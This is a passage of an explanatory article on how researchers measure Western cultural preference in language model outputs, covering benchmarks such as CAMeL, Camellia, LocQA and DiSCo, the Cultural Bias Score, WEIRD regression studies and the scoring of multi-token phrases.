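# Preference for Western culture in language model outputs and how to detect it

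## What it means for a model to favour Western culture

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large amounts of text and respond to text with text. Researchers have found that these models often produce the foods, names, laws and values of Western countries when nothing in the request calls for them, and have built tests to measure how often this happens. The tests look for cultural preference, a systematic tendency to choose, favour or rate more highly what belongs to one culture when the prompt (the text a user enters) does not call for it. Neither "culture" nor "Western" has a settled meaning in this work. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on the variety of model outputs, notes that researchers rarely define culture and instead use proxies such as region, language or food. The list of Western countries also varies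 from study to study.

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Several models had to complete the sentence "For breakfast, people usually eat", which names no country. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered with eggs, toast or cereal. Mistral Large, a French model, offered cereal, toast, eggs or fruit, and the Chinese model Qwen3-8B gave much the same list. None of these answers included congee, idli or injera.

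*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a less harmless case. When an Arabic prompt mentioned going for a drink after Islamic prayer, models suggested alcohol, although the phrase usually means coffee or tea in everyday Arabic.

Cases like these illustrate the problem but don't measure it, partly because calling an answer "Western" is a judgement. Tan and colleagues had eight models grade the same 100 English answers from GPT-4o. GLM4 rated 99 of them free of cultural bias, while Llama 3.1 70B gave that rating to 10.

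The people most affected are users outside the countries a model favours. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model answered a question in Spanish about the emergency number with 911, which works in Mexico and the United States but not in Spain. According to *The Culture Within* (2026), users elsewhere routinely have to supply context that users in English-speaking countries can leave out. A broader worry is that people who draft with the same few tools will come to write and reason alike, and that their output will then be used to train the next models. The psychologist Yalda Daryani and colleagues make this prediction in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, based on a review of other people's studies.

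### From a prompt to an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the standard textbook of the field, uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program picks one of these words, adds it to the text and computes a new set of probabilities. After "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

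A model answers questions the same way. If the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next word, and "Darwin" is probable after "Charles". When a model writes "eggs" after "For breakfast, people usually eat", that word had a high probability at that point. A tester can read the probabilities directly if the developer gives access to them, or estimate them by collecting answers and counting how often each one appears.

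The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text. After each prediction, training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns grammar and facts this way, but also associations. For example, a model that is trained on many sentences like Jurafsky and Martin's "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men.

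Pretraining produces a base model, which is a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, show a base model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It replied with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old, which is a reasonable continuation if the text is a list of exercises. Developers therefore use instruction tuning, in which the model trains on example instructions paired with good responses. Usually, people or other models then compare two answers, and further training pushes the model towards the one they preferred. From here on, "instruction-tuned model" means a model that has been through one or both of these steps.

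A model can acquire a Western lean in pretraining, because the text may contain more about some countries than others, or in later training, because the people who write and rate the example answers bring their own standards. Daryani and colleagues say that companies employ raters from many countries but train them to apply Western criteria.

### Four claims that need different evidence

The breakfast answer invites several conclusions, and it supports some of them much better than others.

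The most modest claim is that a model assigns Western words a higher probability than local ones in a given sentence. To test this, a tester puts a Western and a local entity (a named thing with a cultural association, such as a dish, a first name or a sports club) into the same sentence and compares their probabilities. The Cultural Bias Score is the share of these comparisons in which the Western entity is more probable. Naous and colleagues built it from Arabic sentences posted on social media and found that models strongly favoured Western entities, even in sentences that suited only an Arab one. This finding is about wording, and a model that favours Western entities in this way might still give an Egyptian user the correct Egyptian law.

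Another claim is that the model assumes a Western country by default when the prompt names none. Testing this requires questions whose right answer depends on the country. LocQA, a test built by Mor-Lan and colleagues, consists of such questions in twelve languages. When asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the American one. Defaults vary by topic. In LocQA, the lean towards American answers is clear for questions about government and infrastructure but nearly vanishes for questions about leisure and culture. A test about dishes and a test about laws could therefore give opposite results for the same model and both be correct.

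Rating Western things more highly is different from mentioning them more often. A model could mention the United States often and still describe it unfavourably. To test for higher ratings, a tester needs to hold the mention fixed and compare only the judgements. Naous and colleagues asked models for stories about characters to whom they had given Arab or Western names. "Poor" turned up persistently in the stories about Arab characters, while "wealthy" was more likely in the Western ones. Because the researchers chose the names, the result does not depend on how often a model would have picked an Arab name itself. They also swapped Arab and Western entities into the same sentences and had models label the sentiment. Nearly all the models missed positive sentiment more often when the entity was Arab.

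The last claim is that a model's values, as stated in its opinions on matters such as family, religion or authority, resemble those of Western populations. Researchers test this by giving the model survey questions and comparing its answers with those of national samples. The studies that Daryani and colleagues reviewed suggest that models stress individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. These results don't establish what a model will write on other subjects. A model could answer every survey question like an average Dane and still give the right date for the end of the Indonesian tax year. A model that declines to state opinions may have no measurable values and still recommend toast for breakfast.

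*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) defines cultural preference bias as selecting some cultures' options well above a fair share without being prompted to, and distinguishes it from agreement with surveys and from factual recall. One of its test questions asks "What do people usually have for breakfast?" and offers eggs, porridge, soy milk and toast, which the answer key assigns to the United States, West Java, China and the United Kingdom. Across 304 questions, six models chose British or American options about 35% of the time, compared with 17% if all twelve cultures had equal shares. The same result could support different claims about a model. A model that picks toast may assign the word a higher probability near "breakfast", or it may have assumed that a question in English came from an English-speaking country.

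That test's standard of equal shares is also debatable. Many people in Britain eat porridge, and under equal shares West Java, one province of Indonesia, should be chosen as often as China. The 35% figure shows that choices are concentrated, but how much of that concentration is unfair depends on what a fair share would be.

Not every test finds a Western lean. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors that models produce by default, when no culture is named, with those they produce for particular countries. For time, the default metaphors were closer in meaning to the American ones than to the Indian or Brazilian ones, but they were not significantly closer to the American ones than to the Japanese or Chinese ones. Across all the concepts, the default metaphors did not consistently favour any one culture.

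### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model may state Peru's legal drinking age correctly when the question names Peru, but give the American age when the same question is asked in Spanish without naming a country. Most older benchmarks name the country, so they measure the model's capability to recall the fact, not its tendency to assume a particular country. A model can therefore score high on them and still have a strong American default.

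In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o outputs "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it outputs "green", which is correct there. They measured this difference by comparing accuracy on English questions that began "I live in" a given country with accuracy on the same questions in the local language without that opening. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one small model in Bengali.

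Part of that gap may have nothing to do with culture, because the comparison changes the language along with the context. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tried to separate the two across 13 locales and roughly 80 models, using questions tied to a culture and questions that were not. Once it allowed for a model's general weakness in a language, it found that local languages gave better access to local knowledge in nearly every setting. A wrong answer in Bengali may therefore reflect poor Bengali rather than missing knowledge of Bangladesh or a preference for America.

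The measured preference also depends on the form of the question, so a multiple-choice test can miss a tendency that users see every day. In *The Culture Within*, with no background supplied, Anglophone norms had an advantage of 22 to 26 points when models wrote freely. When models chose from a list, the advantage was at most 11 points, and for one model it disappeared. Naming the country did not fully close the gap between the two formats. When Llama picked the documented local behaviour from a list, its free answer matched that behaviour only 65% of the time, compared with 69% for Gemma and 81% for Qwen.

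Cultural context does not always affect a model's answers consistently. In one case from *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 described the number of eggs in a picture as "some". When a user named Lucas mentioned samba, it answered "half". When the user explicitly said they came from Brazil, it answered "some" again.

### The frequency explanation

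A competing explanation for nearly all these results is that the model repeats what is most common in its training text, and some cultures take up far more of that text than others.

Suppose the pretraining text contains 100 sentences that begin "For breakfast I had", and that 60 continue with "eggs" and 40 with "congee". For each sentence, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the model gives "eggs" probability *p* and "congee" the rest, the average penalty is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.6. A well-trained model thus reproduces the proportions of its text. But if the chatbot always outputs the most probable word, its output is "eggs" every time, so a 60% majority in the text becomes 100% of the answers. Arora and colleagues ran their models at this setting, so a lopsided count of choices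 could come from a fairly mild imbalance in the text.

A tester needs to know why a model leans towards Western culture in order to interpret the result, although the cause makes no difference to someone in Jakarta who wanted an ordinary breakfast suggestion. If the model leans that way only because Western items appear more often in its training text, "favour" is too strong a word, and the remedy is probably to change that text. If the model still leans Western when the items are equally common, something else is contributing.

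The frequency account is hard to rule out, partly because developers of the leading models seldom publish their training text. Researchers have to count words in public collections and hope that the proportions are similar. It is also unclear what to count. "Toast" occurs in wedding speeches, so its total is a poor measure of how often people write about the breakfast food, and totals differ by language. Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o comparable sets of 100 questions in English and in Chinese, and had it grade the answers. In English, 40 answers leaned Western and none East Asian, while in Chinese 8 leaned Western and 38 East Asian. The frequency account would predict such a shift, since Chinese food presumably comes up more often in Chinese text. But the shift could also occur because the model responds to a question in Chinese as if the user were Chinese.

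Arora and colleagues attribute the lean they found to imbalanced training data, but they did not examine any training data. They did add one fact about each option to the prompt, giving every culture equal space, and the British and American share stayed at about 35%. They take this as evidence of a prior fixed deep in the model. It does not help to choose between the explanations, since a habit learned from word counts could be just as stubborn as a lean with some other source. (The prompt was not wholly without effect: Ethiopia's share rose from 3.0% to 4.5%.)

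Two findings suggest that the make-up of the pretraining text only partly explains why models favour Western culture. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered factual questions about countries better in Western languages, in which it includes Russian, and that the composition of the training data only partly explained this. That finding concerns knowledge, so it bears on preference only indirectly. Mor-Lan and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which share the same pretraining text, and found more American answers after tuning.

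## Choosing the contrast: Western, rich or industrialized

An audit of cultural preference compares groups of countries, so the tester has to decide which countries belong to each group before collecting answers. One group is usually labeled "Western", but studies differ on which countries that includes, and most of those countries are also rich, industrialized and democratic. If a model favors Germany over Egypt, the preference might be for any of these properties.

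### Where studies draw the line

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier Arabic test of Western and local entities to nine Asian languages. It counts an entity as Western if it comes from Europe, the United States, Canada or Mexico. It excludes Australia because nearly all the Western entities found in those languages came from Europe and North America. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) defines the West as 38 societies, covering all of Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Israel, but not Mexico. Other audits, such as LocQA, test specifically for American answers.

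Studies of survey answers often use the civilizations defined by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who grouped countries by religion, language and shared roots in ancient Greece and Rome. In *How WEIRD is CHI?*, Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) reduced these groups to a yes-or-no code for whether a country is Western. They also counted every member of the European Union as Western, so a country's code can change when it joins. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) use the same code in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* and note that it classifies Turkey, Japan, South Korea, Chile and Argentina as non-Western.

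A test's result can depend on whether Australia counts as Western. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to rate how appropriate 150 everyday scenarios are, such as arguing at a party, without naming a society. They then compared each model's default ratings with its ratings for 90 named societies. The closest match was the United States for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was Australia, at an average distance of 0.16 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, with the United States second at 0.17. A tester who counts Australia as Western would report that all four models default to the West, while one who uses the list from *Camellia*, which leaves Australia out, would report three because of a 0.01-point difference.

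Conversely, if a model completed a Hindi sentence with a Mexican dish, the dish would count as Western in *Camellia* but not under the grouping of Eriksson and colleagues.

Even a comparison with the United States can use either a model's estimate of what Americans would say or what Americans said in the survey. The default ratings were close to each model's estimate but not especially close to the survey answers. Measured against those answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies, depending on the model.

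### Taking WEIRD apart

Psychologists use the label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) for the populations that behavioural scientists study most. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which of these five properties best predicts how closely a model's stated values match a country's.

The researchers took 47 questions on social values, attitudes and stereotypes from the World Values Survey, which puts the same questionnaire to nationally representative samples around the world. They used human answers from 64 countries and territories. For the model, they chose GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model, over GPT-4, which refused more often and tended to give extreme probabilities that are hard to compare with a spread of human opinion. They told the model to answer as an average person living in a certain country, using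 one version of the prompt that named the country, such as Canada, and one that didn't. Every answer was a number, so they could read the model's probability for each option and compare that distribution with the human one.

The comparison used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. Suppose a question asks how important family is and offers four options, from "very important" to "not at all important". In some country, 80% of people choose the first option and 20% the second. Model A gives these options 60% and 40%. Moving 20% of its answers by one step makes the distributions match, so the distance is 0.2. Model B gives 60% to the first option, 20% to the second and 20% to the last. To match the country, 20% of its answers have to move three steps, so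 the distance is 0.6. A measure that ignored the order of the options would give both models the same score, since each has 20% of its answers in the wrong place.

For ordered options, the distance is the sum of |*F*(*k*) − *G*(*k*)| over every option *k* except the last, where *F*(*k*) is the share of people who chose option *k* or an earlier one, and *G*(*k*) is the same share for the model. Qi and colleagues divided each distance by its maximum, the number of options minus one, which gives 0.07 for model A and 0.2 for model B. They averaged the results over the 47 questions to get one figure per country for each prompt. A lower figure means a closer match.

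Taken one at a time, nearly all the WEIRD scores went with a closer match. This doesn't reveal much, because countries that score high on one tend to score high on the others. A regression estimates what each score adds when the others stay fixed:

| Label | Measure used by Qi and colleagues | Coefficient | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Gross national income per person | −0.47 | .004 |
| Western | Huntington's classification, yes or no | −0.32 | .047 |
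| Democratic | Freedom House rating of political rights | −0.13 | .185 |
| Educated | Mean years of schooling | −0.12 | .355 |
| Industrialized | UN index of competitive manufacturing | 0.01 | .908 |

A negative coefficient means that distance from the model falls as the score rises. If two countries are alike on the other scores and one is a standard deviation richer, the regression predicts that the richer country's distance will be 0.47 standard deviations smaller. The *p*-value is the probability of a coefficient at least this far from zero if the score made no difference. Researchers conventionally look for a *p*-value below .05, and the one for the Western score is only just below that.

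Qi and colleagues call Rich the strongest predictor, but the top two coefficients, for Rich and Western, are in different units. They coded Western countries as 1 and the rest as −1, so the two groups are two units apart. The predicted gap between them is 0.64 standard deviations, and a non-Western country would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations richer than a Western one to close it. Both properties matter in this regression, and it is hard to say which matters more.

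### Do models favour technologically advanced cultures?

The near-zero coefficient for Industrialized counts against this idea, at least in its simple form. Among equally rich countries, those with stronger manufacturing were no closer to the model. However, the model did match advanced economies outside the West well. When Qi and colleagues grouped countries by how well the model matched them on each question, the major East Asian countries and Russia formed their own group. This group was the most industrialized of all, and the model matched it about as well as the group containing the United States. So the model does represent industrial countries relatively well, but the regression gives no reason to attribute this to their manufacturing rather than their incomes.

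Manufacturing is also a narrow measure of technology. The index covers how competitively a country makes goods but leaves out much of what people mean by an advanced culture, such as research or the use of computers. Linxen and colleagues, whose scoring scheme Qi and colleagues adapted, had instead measured Industrialized by gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which makes it almost the same as Rich.

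Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* that models are more accurate about people in wealthier and more technologically advanced countries. They tested nine open models on 59 countries, and for most models accuracy rose with GDP per person, internet use and an index of innovation. But they correlated each measure with accuracy separately. Since rich countries usually have more internet users and more innovation, the results can't show that technology matters apart from wealth.

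Zhou and colleagues found a different order. They used the same five country scores with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen, and checked whether the countries each model matched best also ranked highest on each score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, Democratic came first for every model, at 0.30 to 0.42. Rich reached only 0.15 to 0.18. Industrialized reached 0.11 to 0.17, and was also weak in the study by Qi and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues asked a wider range of questions, including some on politics and trust in institutions, on which people in democracies may well give similar answers. The prominence of wealth in Qi and colleagues' results may therefore depend on their choice of questions.

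### Internet measures as a stand-in for training text

The frequency explanation is that a model matches rich countries better because people there wrote more of its training text. Qi and colleagues had no access to that text, so they used three stand-ins: a country's number of internet users, the share of its population online, and a Freedom House rating of internet freedom. The rating covers obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. They reasoned that censored text may not reflect what people in a country think.

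They then ran a mediation test, which divides the link between wealth and a closer match into an indirect part that runs through the stand-in and a direct part that does not. They excluded the number of internet users at the start because it did not correlate with the match. The share of people online explained no significant part of the link. Internet freedom did, with indirect parts of −0.15 and −0.20 for the two prompts, compared with direct parts of −0.44 and −0.53. Internet freedom thus accounts for roughly a quarter of the link with wealth and somewhat more of the link with being Western, where a direct part also remained.

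This only weakly supports the training-text explanation. Internet freedom does not measure the amount of text, and the East Asian and Russian group matched well without having especially free internet. Judging from the published statistics, only about 46 of the 64 countries had a rating. Qi and colleagues also suggest that the people who rate model answers may come from countries with freer internet. If so, the internet freedom rating partly reflects later training rather than the pretraining text.

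The direct part is equally hard to interpret. A poor stand-in for text frequency will always leave some of the effect unexplained, even if frequency is the whole cause, so the direct part doesn't by itself show a preference that frequency can't explain. Country-level measures also fit loosely in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), where internet access explained only 8% to 24% of the variation in models' errors across countries, and GDP per person 11% to 27%. These ranges are so similar that either measure could be standing in for the other.

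### How far to trust the split

To separate the effect of wealth from that of being Western, a regression relies on the few countries that have one without the other. Japan, Singapore and Taiwan are rich and non-Western, while the Philippines, which Qi and colleagues count as Western, is much poorer. The overlap between the five scores was within the usual limits, but at the upper limit they report, it would make a coefficient's standard error about 1.7 times as large as it would be with unrelated scores. The 64 countries are also not independent cases, since neighbours often share a language, a religion and a history. The *p*-value for Western is .047, so recoding a few countries could change whether it is statistically significant.

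Joseph Henrich, one of the psychologists who coined WEIRD in 2010, objects to this kind of exercise in principle. In a 2024 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he describes the label as a rhetorical device to make researchers think about whom they study, with no theory behind the letters. He criticises studies that score countries letter by letter. He also warns against placing societies on a single line from WEIRD to non-WEIRD, and against treating "non-WEIRD" as a category, which would be like dividing animals into penguins and non-penguins. He prefers a tool that measures the cultural distance between populations.

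Qi and colleagues reply that they don't assume any letter of WEIRD is theoretically important. They only test which letters are associated with the bias, because researchers often use WEIRD to mean Western and then take East Asia as the contrast. This is a fair defence of the regression as a description, but it doesn't justify concluding that the model favours the rich because income predicts the match. The objection to a single line also applies in full to the combined WEIRD score that Zhou and colleagues also compute. The tool derives cultural distance from global surveys, so using that distance to explain how a model answers survey questions would be partly circular.

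The five-score regression also used an older model, and nobody appears to have repeated it on one from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is by Eriksson and colleagues, who also asked their four models to estimate the average rating in each named society. The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between error and the Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Most of this relation disappeared once the researchers allowed for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its average ratings varied between scenarios. The models' ratings varied widely, so they fitted societies whose ratings did the same, and these tend to be the developed ones. Development and this variation are closely related (a correlation of 0.71), so the analysis can't show for certain which one matters.

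An example from Jian and colleagues may show a similar effect. About 60% of Americans say they trust their family completely, compared with over 95% of Iraqis. The model GLM-4-9B put both at around 40%. Jian and colleagues interpret this as a pull towards the American answer. But any model that avoids extreme answers will land nearer to 60% than to 95%, whatever it has learned about either country. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) likewise finds newer models close to WEIRD populations, but attributes this largely to the survey instrument.

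Some recent studies separate the labels by design. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models act as gatekeepers choosing between a requester from the Global North and one from the Global South, and analysed region and national income separately. GPT, Gemini and Claude favoured poorer countries. When a Global South country was ten times richer, its odds of selection were nine to ten times lower. Two small open models did the opposite and picked the Global South requester only 11% to 13% of the time, even at equal income. Comparing only North with South could not have shown whether the models were responding to income or to region. These decisions involve need as well as culture, so they don't contradict the survey results. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) instead stays within one region, comparing 30 European countries. It finds differences in how well models match their populations,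 which a single label for Europe could not explain.

### What to fix in writing before testing

The tester should first list every country in each group and decide where doubtful cases such as Australia, Mexico, Israel, Turkey and the Philippines belong. If the claim concerns wealth or technology, the tester should also name the measure, its source and its year. "Industrialized" is too vague to test until the tester defines it by either income or manufacturing.

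The list should include countries that help distinguish a preference for the West from a preference for wealth. If "West" means all of Europe, a test could compare Germany, Japan, Albania and Egypt. A model that prefers the West should favor Germany and Albania, while one that prefers wealth should favor Germany and Japan. People also write far more about Japan than about Albania, which could affect the results, so the test also needs a measure of corpus frequency, preferably one closer to the training text than national internet statistics.

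The tester should also state whether prompts will name a country, and whether they will compare the model's answers with what people in a country say or with what the model estimates those people would say. For survey questions, the tester should choose the distance measure in advance and decide how to allow for countries whose answers are unusually uniform.

Finally, the plan should specify which result would count against the hypothesis. Eriksson and colleagues registered two predictions before they queried three of their four models, and both held. They did not register the link with development, so it remains exploratory.

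## Comparing the probabilities of paired phrases

Once a tester has fixed the two groups of countries, computing the Cultural Bias Score (CBS) takes five steps:

1. Collect entities of one type, such as dishes or first names, for both cultures.
2. Have native speakers label each one as local, Western or neither, and drop the last group.
3. Collect or write sentences in the local language with a gap where such an entity would go.
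4. Put every entity into every gap and record its probability there.
5. Count how often the Western entity is more probable than the local one.

For a sentence *t*, with *N* local entities *a* and *M* Western entities *b*, the score is:

CBS(*t*) = 100 × (number of pairs in which *P*(*b* | *t*) > *P*(*a* | *t*)) ÷ (*N* × *M*)

Here *P*(*b* | *t*) is the probability that entity *b* fills the gap in sentence *t*. The tester averages the result over all sentences for each entity type, then across the types.

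Suppose the local entity is koshari, an Egyptian dish of rice, lentils and pasta, and the Western ones are pizza, lasagne and paella. With two sentences and some made-up probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Sentence | koshari | pizza | lasagne | paella | Western entity ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For our Egyptian dinner tonight I made ___ | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 2 of 3 |
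| The Arab dish I miss most is ___ | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0 of 3 |

The first sentence scores 66.7% and the second 0%, so the CBS is 33.3%.

The score ignores the size of the gap between the two probabilities. In the first sentence, lasagne would count the same with a probability of 0.0041 as with 0.6. If many pairs are nearly tied, a slight change in the model can move the score a lot. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, trained a model to change its cultural preferences. In sentences without a cultural cue, the average gap between the two entities' log-probabilities (the logarithms of their probabilities) moved by less than one unit, while the CBS rose from 43% to 50%. The typical gap is therefore worth reporting alongside the CBS.

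### CAMeL: Arab and Western entities in Arabic

Naous and colleagues introduced the score alongside CAMeL, the Arabic benchmark in *Having Beer after Prayer?*. Its 20,368 entities are first names, dishes, drinks, cities, authors, places of worship, football clubs and 119 items of clothing.

The researchers took the cities, authors and clubs from Wikidata, a public database that usually records which country each belongs to. Wikidata had few Arabic entries for names, dishes and drinks, so they also searched Arabic web pages for phrases that often come just before such an entity, such as "sister named", and extracted up to two of the words that followed. This gave 5,000 to 10,000 candidates per type, most of them useless. Two native speakers sorted the candidates into Arab, Western, other foreign, not specific to a culture, and not an entity. Their agreement score was 0.93, where 1 is perfect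 agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers didn't use a language model to build the lists, so the lists don't reflect a model's biases.

The sentences came from posts on Twitter/X, with a gap in place of the entity the writer had mentioned. In 250 of them, only an Arab entity fits, as when someone boasts of their Arab cooking and says what they made today. In the other 378, either an Arab or a Western entity fits, as when someone complains that a dish is worse than anything you could ever eat. *Camellia* later called the two sets of sentences "grounded" and "neutral". Models like GPT use only the text before the gap, so the researchers reworded some grounded sentences to put the Arab cue before it.

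In each run they drew 50 entities per type at random and computed the CBS. These are some of the averages over all types:

| Model | Main languages | Grounded sentences | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraGPT2 large | Arabic | 45.5% | 46.1% |
| ARBERT | Arabic | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| CAMeLBERT | Arabic | 57.1% | 60.3% |
| mBERT | Many | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| XLM-R large | Many | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Many | 62.5% | 60.9% |
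| BLOOM | Many | 63.5% | 61.7% |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern in their scores is still instructive. Naous and colleagues describe a noticeable preference for Western entities, which is a fair description of GPT-3.5 and BLOOM. However, a model that scores 46% gives the Arab entity the higher probability slightly more often than not. The Arab cue made little difference for nearly all the models. The two columns are never more than about three points apart, and five of the 22 model versions scored higher on the grounded sentences than on the neutral ones.

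The averages also combine types with very different results. On grounded sentences, XLM-R large preferred churches to mosques 84% of the time but preferred Western women's names to Arab ones only 39% of the time. With a different mix of types, the average could easily have been on the other side of 50%.

Naous and colleagues tried to strengthen the cue in two ways. Putting a special marker for "Arab" before the sentence had little effect, while adding a few Arab entities as examples lowered the score for most models.

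They also tested whether Arabic that is built like English encourages Western completions. An Arabic verb already shows who its subject is, so speakers often leave out the word for "I", which English requires. When the researchers removed it from the neutral sentences, the score fell for 16 of 21 models. They suggest that some Arabic training text is translated from English and has Western content as well as English-like grammar. The evidence is thin, because almost all the falls were under two points, while the scores varied by up to five points between runs. BLOOM had by far the largest fall, from 65.6% to 61.7%, but its published scores for the separate entity types suggest that it started nearer 62%.

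### What the story and sentiment tests add

Naous and colleagues used an odds ratio to compare the adjectives in the models' stories about Arab and Western characters. Suppose "poor" appears 5 times in the Western stories and 20 times in the Arab stories, with 1,000 other adjectives in each set. The odds are 0.005 and 0.02, and their ratio is 0.25. A ratio well below 1 means the adjective is typical of the Arab stories. Many of the Arab stories opened with a hero born into a poor and modest family. Words for wealth were typical of stories about Western men but not Western women.

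The sentiment test used the grounded sentences, which produced about 12,000 examples for each culture once filled. In addition to the missed positive sentiment for Arab entities described earlier, the researchers checked for sentences wrongly labelled as positive and found no clear pattern. Using grounded sentences is a weakness here because a Western entity makes them odd. Someone who praises their Arab cooking and then serves lasagne may be joking, which could affect the label.

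### Camellia: nine Asian languages

In October 2025, Naous and colleagues extended the test in *Camellia*. It covers Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. The researchers group the last four as Indian, which makes six cultures in total. *Camellia* has 19,530 entities and 2,173 sentences. The Chinese sentences come from Weibo and Xiaohongshu because China blocks X. The researchers dropped the clothing category because people in China and Japan now wear traditional dress mainly on special occasions and seldom write about it. They used cricket clubs instead of football clubs for India and Pakistan.

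The instructions to the annotators limit what the results can mean. A dish counted as Indian only if it would fit a sentence about trying some Indian food. Annotators therefore excluded bread, butter, milk and tea, along with brands such as Coca-Cola. The test compares dishes like dosa with dishes like lasagne and leaves out much of what people eat and drink every day.

The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Aya Expanse 32B and Gemma 3 27B. On grounded sentences, where the researchers expected a good model to score 0% to 5%, most scores were between 30% and 40%. These scores are lower than in CAMeL, but the languages, entities and scoring rule all differ, so the gap doesn't show that models improved. Scores on neutral sentences were only slightly higher. By entity type, they ranged from about 5% for dishes in Chinese and Urdu to nearly 75% for authors in Vietnamese and Japanese.

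Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, while Llama did better in Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese. In each case, the stronger model's token vocabulary also covers the languages' scripts better than the other model's does. Both the results and the vocabulary coverage probably reflect how much text in each language the developers used.

The sentiment results differed from the Arabic ones. Llama and Gemma tended to link Western entities with negative sentiment, and Qwen often linked Asian entities with positive sentiment, especially in Indian languages. A model can give a Western dish the higher probability in a context where it doesn't fit and still label sentences about Western dishes negative more often, so it makes sense to report the two tests separately.

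Lee and colleagues ran both benchmarks on smaller models in 2026. They adjusted each probability for how common the entity is, so their scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The average CBS on grounded sentences was 43% across ten languages and four models. Gemma 3 12B scored about 47% on both grounded and neutral sentences, so the cue had no visible effect. Telling Llama 3.1 8B that it was a person with the relevant cultural background barely changed its score on grounded sentences, from 36.4% to 36.2%.

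### Scoring phrases of several tokens

Many entity names consist of several tokens, and how a tester combines the tokens' probabilities can reverse the result. Suppose a model splits "koshari" into three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it. "Pizza" is a single token with a probability of 0.02.

The probability that the model writes the whole word "koshari" is the product of its token probabilities, 0.0045. The logarithm of this product is −4.61 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −5.40. The logarithm for "pizza" is −3.91, so "pizza" scores higher. If the tester divides each logarithm by the number of tokens, "koshari" gets −1.80 and "pizza" stays at −3.91, so "koshari" scores higher. For this pair, the CBS goes from 100% to 0% without any change in the model.

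CAMeL averages over the tokens, while *Camellia* multiplies their probabilities. Lee and colleagues also use the sum of logarithms, because two phrases with equal averages may not be equally likely to appear in the output. This argument is strong when the claim is about what a model tends to write.

Every extra token lowers the sum, which puts long phrases at a disadvantage. In many languages, this will hurt local entities most if the model's vocabulary has few tokens for their script. Averaging tends to overcorrect, because once the first token of a word such as "koshari" has appeared, the rest are often nearly certain and pull the average up. In grammar tests in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), two-token singular verbs always had a higher average than the one-token plural forms after the early stages of training. *Under the Influence* (2026) concludes that averaging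 replaces a bias towards short phrases with one that depends on how the model splits words.

Dividing the sum by the number of characters is a compromise. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) explains that if two models give a phrase exactly the same probability but split it into different numbers of tokens, their scores per token will differ, while their scores per character will be the same. According to *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), dividing by characters removes the length bias, but phrases that are probable whatever the question need a separate correction.

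A sensible plan is to use the sum of the token log probabilities as the main score, repeat the count with that sum divided by the number of characters, and repeat it again using only pairs whose two phrases have the same number of tokens. If the three versions rank the cultures differently, the result reflects the scoring rule more than the model.

### Translated sentences and closed models

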